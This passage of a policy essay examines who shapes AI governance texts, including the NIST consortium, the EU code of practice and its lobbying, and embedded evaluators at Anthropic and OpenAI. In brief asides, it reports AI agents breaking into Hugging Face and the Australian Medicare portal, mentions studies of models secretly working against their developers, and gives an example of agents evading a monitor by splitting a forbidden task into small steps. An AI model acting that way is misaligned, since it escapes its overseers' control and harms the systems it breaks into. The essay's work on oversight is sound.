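If meetings made no difference, governments and donors could save money by sending good summaries instead. If the group with practitioners did best, governments and donors would have a reason to pay nurses and data labellers to take part. It would be more awkward if sponsors agreed in the meetings that a fault was real and then left it in the bill. That would suggest they left it for some reason other than ignorance, and the organisers should ask them who had objected to the change.

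Comparing offices that got an AI fellow with those that applied and missed out would be more reliable if fellowship programmes chose among the suitable applicants by lottery. Collecting enough offices would take several years, but the programmes already have the applications and could run a lottery at no cost.

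## Who shapes the text when several sectors write it together?

After a briefing or a fellowship, policymakers still write the rules themselves. In co-production, the people who study a problem and the people who have to act on it design the research or policy together. Several AI bodies aim for something like this, but while some participants can argue over every clause, others have joined video calls in which they couldn't unmute themselves.

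Four of these bodies write texts meant to guide how people build, test or regulate AI:

| Body | Who takes part | Who sets the agenda | Who writes | Must the writers answer objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI consortium | About 280 organisations | A federal agency, following government priorities | Task groups | No public rule says so |
| EU code of practice | Nearly 400 organisations | The AI Act and the AI Office | 13 independent experts | Not one by one |
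| European AI standards committee | Delegates of national standards bodies | The European Commission, by formal request | The delegates | Yes, if a national body objects |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Just over 30 writers, plus reviewers | Governments and the chair's team | Mostly academics | No |

### A US consortium that went quiet

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium began work in January 2024 under the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to help develop ways of measuring AI's safety. Its first members included Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and several universities (NIST, 2024). The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, was a provisional member.

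The NIST AI consortium grew from about 200 member organisations to about 280. But in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders could not check whether members had done useful work in private.

That month, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST AI Consortium, and gave it new aims, including the adoption of AI and the promotion of American systems. The change followed a recommendation in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the change. NIST set up six task groups, one of which writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then hands to private standards bodies.

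NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026. By October, it had rewritten its call for members to refer to "super intelligence" instead of AI, and was asking applicants for expertise in subjects such as "Super Intelligence Metrology". It also told them that only members would receive the full list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes, so the public still can't see what the consortium has achieved.

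The membership rules make it hard for frontline practitioners to contribute. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, individuals can't join, and a member organisation must name everyone who takes part in its research agreement with NIST, even those who help informally or temporarily. A software vendor would have to amend its agreement before it could bring the triage nurse to one meeting to explain why the sepsis alert goes off after patients use an inhaler. The rule has a purpose, because agreements of this kind settle who owns inventions and who may see confidential material, but it suits permanent research staff much better than a nurse who can spare only an afternoon.

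The amended agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a short approved one, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. They are supposed to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A member who thinks NIST ignored a serious objection would therefore have trouble telling anyone outside the consortium.

### Relationships or translation

Published before those limits took effect, *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) compares the consortium with the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of researchers and officials. The paper argues that getting research into policy depends on building relationships, and that academics, policymakers and practitioners don't meet on equal terms. For both reasons, it argues, social scientists need to do more than "translate" their findings into simpler writing for policymakers, as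 they are often urged to do. It also recommends existing routes into government that academics may not know about.

The collaborative is mainly a broker. It has more than 500 members and matches officials with experts, according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*. It works with governors' offices, agencies, legislators and representatives of state attorneys general. Six of the eight people on its steering committee work at universities, and one works for the city of San Francisco. An earlier description by Data & Society mentioned only researchers and government leaders, but the current one adds practitioners.

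Its founders wanted relationships that would outlast any official's term and any administration. This is sensible, since one change of government altered both the consortium's name and its purpose. A network outside government is safer from such changes, but it can't put a sentence into a rule unless an official agrees.

The case for relationships is plausible, but *Troubling translation* can't establish it, because the two bodies it studies differ in size, purpose and funding as well as in how their members get to know one another. Two of its four authors also have ties to the collaborative. Charley Johnson used to lead it, according to Data & Society, and Erie Meyer sits on the steering committee. Meyer, a former federal technologist, also wrote the testimonial on its website, where she calls the difference it made to her work "night and day". Johnson and Meyer know the collaborative better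 than an outsider could, but someone with no part in it should evaluate it.

The matching service in the US Congress is a better test. It had modest effects at most, and the relationships that lasted were with its staff rather than with the researchers. If relationships matter more than translation, the most important relationship may be with the broker who makes the match.

### How the EU wrote its code

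The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice left a much better public record. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the negotiations and left the duties vague. They provided for a code because formal standards would have taken too long to fill the gap.

Under the Act, the AI Office may invite the companies that provide models to help draw up a code. Civil society organisations, academics and other groups "may support the process". The office therefore didn't have to include anyone from outside industry, but it did. *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC), lists small businesses, academics, AI safety experts and copyright holders among the contributors.

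The official figure is over 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl report in *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, but they put the number of organisations taking part at nearly 400. One figure may count people and the other organisations.

Both groups accept that the drafters were independent experts, but they object that model providers had access to those experts that others lacked. Providers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which suggests a little over 30 invitees, or less than a tenth of the organisations taking part. Insiders said the other participants didn't receive the minutes, despite a promise to share them.

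The other 350 or so organisations attended working group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions through an app before a meeting, other participants voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. This is a fair way to ration time, but it disadvantages questions that draw on unusual knowledge. A question about how data labellers check each other's work might interest five people in a group of hundreds and never reach the top ten.

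The European Commission had promised that working group members could speak in meetings. According to the two campaign groups, members had to apply for a speaking slot, and the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies but couldn't get a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

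Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. It was right about the number of organisations, but the developers were the ones with direct access to the chairs. Civil society groups disagreed about the process. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some praised its inclusiveness but found that its speed and technical demands kept people out.

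The Commission also hired a consortium of consultants to help the drafters. Wavestone, the firm that led it, helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The other members were Intellera, part of the consultancy Accenture, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose paying members included Apple, Google and Meta. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters.

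Someone who turns a 20-page submission into two paragraphs decides which points the drafters see. The campaigners found no example of a distorted summary. A professor of public management told them that the firms' ties to AI companies weren't automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought they could be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies.

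### The clause on discrimination

Changes between drafts are better evidence of influence than the number of meetings. The code's second draft, from December 2024, separated "systemic risks", which companies had to assess and reduce, from additional risks that they only had to consider. It listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

Google and Microsoft then sent EU governments confidential papers in which they asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. The campaigners obtained both papers and found that the request was worded identically. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to the list of optional risks. Companies now had to examine such a risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

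The final code, published that July, requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether discrimination by their model counts as one.

The two companies got what they asked for, but their lobbying may not have been the reason. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Because a small, simple program can also discriminate against thousands of people, a careful lawyer might have concluded without any lobbying that discrimination didn't fit the definition. Another could reply that the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. The chairs had to choose between these two defensible readings.

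Copyright holders similarly kept some protections, though fewer than they had in the second draft. Under that draft, companies would check the copyright status of datasets they got from others ("due diligence"). Under the third, they would only make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the final code contains five copyright measures, including one on respecting publishers' refusals when collecting text from the web. Dawn reports that the experts also recommended keeping known piracy sites out of the data.

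### The clause on outside assessment

The requirement for outsiders to test powerful models survived better. One participant told the campaigners that industry's resistance to it was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The first draft already called for independent experts to assess models that posed systemic risks. The third required developers to get an outside assessment before releasing a model, unless it was similar to one they had already shown to be safe. It also required them to let other researchers examine the model after release.

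The final text keeps both parts. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions. One covers models at least as safe as a comparable model that has already passed. The other applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The company can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

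After release, developers must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model. They may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI researchers in 2024. Independent researchers had wanted such protection for some time, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters took the idea from that proposal.

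Two clauses aren't enough to judge who won overall, and the campaigners had an obvious reason to choose discrimination and copyright as their examples. Still, the difference between how discrimination and outside testing were treated may reflect what each would have required of developers. Developers already paid outsiders to test some of their models, so agreeing to the testing requirement changed little for them. Checking every model for discrimination would have been a new task and might have revealed unlawful behaviour.

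### What the EU said, and what companies said

The campaigners asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no reply when they published. When the final code came out in July, EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened it, Dawn reported. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain partly defended the process as a possible compromise, in which officials included civil society without having to and gave model providers direct access in return.

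Companies were also unhappy. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls the draft rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" and describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Most of the chairs were in fact academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

The final code was due in May 2025. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) attribute its delay partly to criticism from American companies and the Trump administration. The US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code in April (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). A week before the code was published, 46 chief executives of European companies also asked the EU to pause its rules. Nemitz and Oueslati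 (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks, after most participants had sent their last comments.

Complaints from both sides don't show that the code is balanced. A company that gets most of what it wants still has reason to complain about the rest, because complaining may win further concessions.

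### Who can afford to walk away

The code is voluntary, which probably gave the large developers more influence over the text than their separate workshops did. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. An anonymous civil society representative told the campaigners that a code without those signatures would be "a joke", and that officials would therefore concede enough to get companies to sign.

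Reporters Without Borders, which was worried about deepfakes and propaganda, left the process, and the drafting went on without it. Other civil society groups considered leaving. They feared that staying would make the process look legitimate, but also that leaving would make the text even weaker.

Threatening not to sign gives a company only limited influence. Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025, but the code went ahead without it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply. According to the Maltese authority, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models in August 2026.

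Signing the code doesn't settle what a company must do either. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that it leaves providers considerable discretion over how they meet their obligations. The discrimination clause is an example. Although the argument over the text has ended, each company still interprets it, with no working group of outsiders present.

### The committee that writes European AI standards

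For high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU relies on formal standards. A company that follows one can presume it meets the corresponding part of the AI Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards at the Commission's request.

National standards bodies send the delegates, but employers usually pay for their time. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The count doesn't measure how often each person attends or drafts, but company employees probably attend more often too, because writing a standard takes years of meetings and charities can seldom spare someone for that long.

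The committee has one advantage over the code's working groups, which is that it has to record its decision on any objection a national body makes to a draft. A hospital association could persuade its national body to submit a complaint about software alerts, and would eventually get an answer. But the association would have to know that the committee existed and, in many countries, pay for a copy of the finished standard.

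### A report that nobody has to sign

Companies have less leverage over the text of the *International AI Safety Report*. It doesn't need signatories, so a developer that dislikes a paragraph can't threaten to withhold its signature.

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. They include the large American developers and smaller firms such as Digital Umuganda, which builds AI for African languages. The 30 reviewers listed under civil society include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, and RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. "Civil society" in a list like this seems to mean any organisation that is neither a company nor a state.

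The report draws on research that includes AI companies' papers about their own models. The 2025 edition marked these with an asterisk so that readers could allow for the source. A company can therefore get its view of a model into the evidence by publishing a technical report, but a content moderator who has seen the same model fail every day for a year has nothing the writers could cite.

One remedy would be to collect practitioners' observations in a form that a scientific report can use. A university could ask 200 content moderators the same questions and publish the results, which the report's writers could then judge as they would any other study. This would cost much less than inviting moderators to review a long technical document and make better use of what they know.

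### Partnerships that companies started

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that writes guidance on responsible AI. Critics complain that it is too close to industry. *Regulating Reality* (2025) answers that the Partnership's board balances companies with public-interest bodies and that most of its partners have always been civil society organisations.

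That majority doesn't hold across all of the partnership's work. *Regulating Reality* names the organisations that formally took part in examples of its work on synthetic media, such as deepfakes. Ten are technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Three are media organisations, and six count as civil society, including a research institute at Stanford University. The companies probably took part because they would have to carry out the guidance. Still, someone judging who shaped a document should count the people who worked on it, not the organisation's members.

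In October 2024, Partnership on AI and MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI, held an online workshop for practitioners and policy analysts. According to the partnership's *AI Safety in Practice*, participants wanted separate guidance for those who train a model, those who adapt it and those who build it into a product. They also wanted testers to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass. *AI Safety in Practice* notes that the EU's draft code concentrated on the companies that provide models.

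This was useful advice from practitioners, and it came while the EU was still drafting. But the workshop's only public result was a blog post that names no participants and records no disagreements. Nobody had to respond to it, and nothing shows that the EU's drafters read it.

### What seems to give outsiders influence

Having independent experts write the text probably helps, but it wasn't enough to give all participants in the EU code an equal hearing. Outsiders seem to do better when they see a draft at the same time as everyone else, when they have long enough to read it, and when the text can succeed without the signature of the companies it covers. If so, a body that wants to hear from nurses should focus less on how many of them take part and more on who can delay or block the text.

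Requiring writers to answer objections should help too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which inspired calls for a similar body on AI, has its authors respond to every review comment and publishes the comments with the responses. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments. Readers can look up what a critic said about a paragraph and why the authors kept it.

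But a duty to answer comments doesn't give participants equal influence. Courts can strike down a US agency's rule if the agency ignores significant comments, though the agency can answer a charity's objection thoroughly without changing the rule. Businesses still influence final rules more than other groups do, according to the research that Tran and colleagues reviewed.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Campaigners wrote the most detailed account of the EU process, two of the people who studied the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative helped run it, and NIST controls what members say about its consortium. Nobody has compared two versions of the same code written under different rules. Almost any of the many differences between the EU code and the *International AI Safety Report* could explain why one drew more lobbying.

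### How to find out

The Commission could answer much of the question about its own code because it has the written comments on each draft. If it released them, with trade secrets removed, researchers could split each submission into separate requests, such as "make discrimination optional". Readers who didn't know who had made each request could then judge whether the next draft moved towards it, away from it or neither.

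Comparing the groups' overall success rates would be misleading, because companies might ask for easier things. Researchers would need to compare requests for similar amounts of change with similar support from other participants. They should also include requests made in the providers' workshops, if minutes exist. The complaint about privileged access would be much weaker if companies succeeded no more often than charities with comparable requests, but the Commission would have to explain a success rate twice that of charities.

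A body drafting a new code could also test whether requiring drafters to answer requests makes them more likely to change the text. It would group identical requests, choose half of the groups at random, and require the drafters to publish a reasoned answer to each chosen group. If this raised the share of requests that change the text from 10% to 15%, the experiment would need about 1,400 distinct requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few hundred long submissions could contain that many.

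The drafters might think harder about every request, which would make the duty look less useful than it is. They might also accept a request because that is easier than explaining a refusal, so independent reviewers should judge whether the changes improved the code.

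## Can evaluators work inside AI companies and stay independent?

The EU code requires outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, but someone who tests a finished model from outside misses much of what its developer knows. Embedded evaluators work inside the company. People who blame secrecy for the gap between companies and policymakers want more embedded evaluators, while those who fear regulatory capture expect them to make friends with their hosts or soften reports to get invited back. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators work inside them, on terms that outsiders can compare.

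Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside AI companies. Outside testers usually got a model shortly before its public release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a much earlier stage of development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught them. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everything its models do. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants this kind of work, but the Hugging Face example is hard to rebut.

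### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and described its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

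OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed as much more restrictive. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

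| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, data and records |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Delay | METR's first assessment came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for one |
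| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None for the first assessment, but free use of models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

Most of the details in the OpenAI column come from the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks on site from early December, that OpenAI must approve each of them, and that OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working at OpenAI for four months.

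Two of the restrictions affect whether frontline knowledge gets out, and the first covers conversations. Suppose a model tester at OpenAI tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that a monitor misses agents that split a forbidden task into small steps. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of knowledge that evaluators went inside to collect.

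The second restriction concerns models that OpenAI hasn't released. Transluce will have access to at least one, but can share its results on that model only with OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal model. If Transluce had tested that model beforehand on these terms and found it likely to do something similar, Transluce could not have published the result.

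Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but fell short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. If the report is right, Goodfire showed some independence by refusing, but its position as an assessor is awkward because OpenAI might still buy it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

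The OpenAI assessments have only just begun, so nearly all the evidence on what embedding produces comes from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

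METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

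The "twice as fast" estimate is a judgement, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence for it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and this is the kind of evidence readers would most want to see for themselves.

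METR published a second document the same day about Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low but also called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but sounded more confident than the private report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible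 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is the best evidence so far that access is worth having, because only someone who had read both versions could see how much uncertainty the public sentence left out.

### Does public disagreement show independence?

METR publicly criticised its host's report a week after its staff finished an eleven-week stay at the company. The subject matters a great deal to the company, and a less independent evaluator would have softened the criticism or left the comparison out.

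METR was already willing to disagree with Anthropic before it had desks there. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Embedding therefore didn't create METR's willingness to disagree, and we can say only that it hadn't ended that willingness by November.

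The disagreement also did Anthropic fairly little harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A finding of rapid acceleration supports that argument, and Anthropic has since said it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. The sentence in the August report was embarrassing, but a finding that stopped a product launch or drove away a large customer would be a harder test.

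### What the redactions show

One complaint is that the public has to take METR's word. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is worse for AI than for a company's accounts, because accountants check standard claims by settled methods. There is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, so evaluators have to make judgements that other experts might reject. If the evidence stays secret, the field can't learn which judgements were good, which it needs to know before anyone can write safety standards.

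Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. If the evidence would help competitors train stronger models sooner, anyone worried about the pace of AI should want it kept from them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which reason applied to a particular passage.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's control over a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they knew few secrets. METR's November team knew many more, and Anthropic removed much of what they wrote. Deeper access is likely to produce more redactions even when a company behaves well.

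The breadth of the redaction right matters more. In October, Anthropic described narrow categories of information it could redact, but according to METR's November documents, it could redact "any non-public information". METR had begun the work two months before the announcement, so older terms may explain the difference. METR's next assessment should show whether the narrow categories apply in practice.

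Under the October terms, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. That gives it some leverage if it is willing to antagonize a company it relies on for equipment.

### What resident bank examiners do

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keep permanent teams at these banks. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and test whether loans are as safe as the bank claims. Their agencies can fine a bank, stop it from expanding or order it to change a practice.

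Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, including each bank's rating. The system works without publicity because the agencies can force banks to act. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions but can't make Anthropic do anything.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also thinks its people are too close to the company, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would treat living with or dating someone at the audited company as a conflict of interest.

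Other critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money into preventing AI catastrophes (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Friendship with a company's staff would tend to make an evaluator lenient, and a background in effective altruism might make the same evaluator quicker to see danger, but these effects may not cancel out.

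### What studies of bank supervision found

Close supervision seems to make banks safer. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank that is among the largest in its district gets more of its supervisors' time than a similar bank in a district with many larger banks. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used this difference to study the effects of supervision. They found that the banks that got more attention made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, but grew just as fast.

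Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Dozens of examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and that the regulator had missed warning signs in the reports it received.

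The evidence on how closeness affects supervisors is partly anecdotal. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors hadn't seen the crisis coming. Staff told him about deference to the banks and a reluctance to contradict their own bosses. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why she lost her job, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. If her account is right, the pressure came from her own employer rather than the bank. At METR, the equivalent would be a manager toning down a report to protect the next agreement on access.

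*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, provides much stronger evidence. The law requires state and federal examiners to take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures. Concern for the local economy seemed to explain part of the leniency, and limited resources explained some of it, but the researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

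The study examined rotation between agencies, not rotation of individual examiners. The OCC also moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years, but there is less good evidence on whether this helps. For AI, the finding suggests having a second evaluator with different loyalties repeat some of the first one's work. METR is due to assess OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which will make it possible to compare the companies but not to compare evaluators.

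Later jobs in industry seem to do less damage to independence than many people assume. In another 2014 paper, Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi followed the careers of thousands of bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, perhaps because strict and complicated rules make an ex-regulator's knowledge more valuable. If examiners went easy on banks in return for jobs, more should have left when enforcement was light. Individual conflicts of interest are still possible. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there in 2002. After a money-laundering scandal at the bank, Congress made senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they had supervised. OpenAI's protocols for assessors also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. AI evaluators may need such rules more than bank examiners do, because they work in a small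 field where the companies they assess are also the best-paying employers.

The pollution audits in Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues redesigned with the regulator there, are a better guide on payment. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit. In the experiment, the researchers had auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees by taking no payment. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which evaluators to let in, so even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose if its reputation depends on access.

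### A committee asks for the missing evidence

METR's conclusions reached at least one legislature within weeks, but they probably had little effect on the report it was preparing. The UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science approved the text of *Guardrails for growth* (2026) only five days after METR published. The report, released on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

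On 27 November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can keep material from publication and still share it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

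Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it fears that other developers will learn from the evidence, but the few MPs who would see it don't develop AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and about whether MPs could interpret material that METR found ambiguous. Both worries would be smaller if staff of the AI Security Institute, who have the technical background and already test Anthropic's models, read the report and told the committee whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

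The British government has said less. In late November, an MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about powers to halt AI development. In reply, the minister mentioned the institute's testing and forthcoming technical standards, but not METR (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). Neither the question nor the answer shows whether METR's work contributed to the pause.

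The assessment probably changed some minds outside government. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many people to expect faster progress. That is conceptual use, and it happened even though hardly any of those people had seen the evidence.

### Logs of refusals, redactions and decisions

Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by keeping three public logs. The first would list each request for access, its date and whether the company granted it. Transluce has promised to report what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. The second would list each redaction, the category that justified it and whether any conclusion depended on the redacted material. The third would record what the company did about each finding within, say, 90 days, including findings it rejected.

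Somebody who works for neither side and can see the hidden text would need to check the redaction log. They could sample redacted and published passages and mark which reflect badly on the company. If 40% of the published passages do and 60% of the redacted ones do, samples of about 100 each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should be between passages on the same kind of subject, because evidence of rapid acceleration can be both alarming and useful to competitors. A large remaining gap would suggest that the company was citing trade secrets to hide bad news.

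It is hard to tell whether an evaluator influenced a company's decision to fix a fault, because the company's own staff may have been going to fix it anyway. To help separate the two, the company could list its planned changes and deposit the list with a third party before the evaluator reports. Changes that match a finding but weren't on the list would be reasonable evidence of the evaluator's influence.

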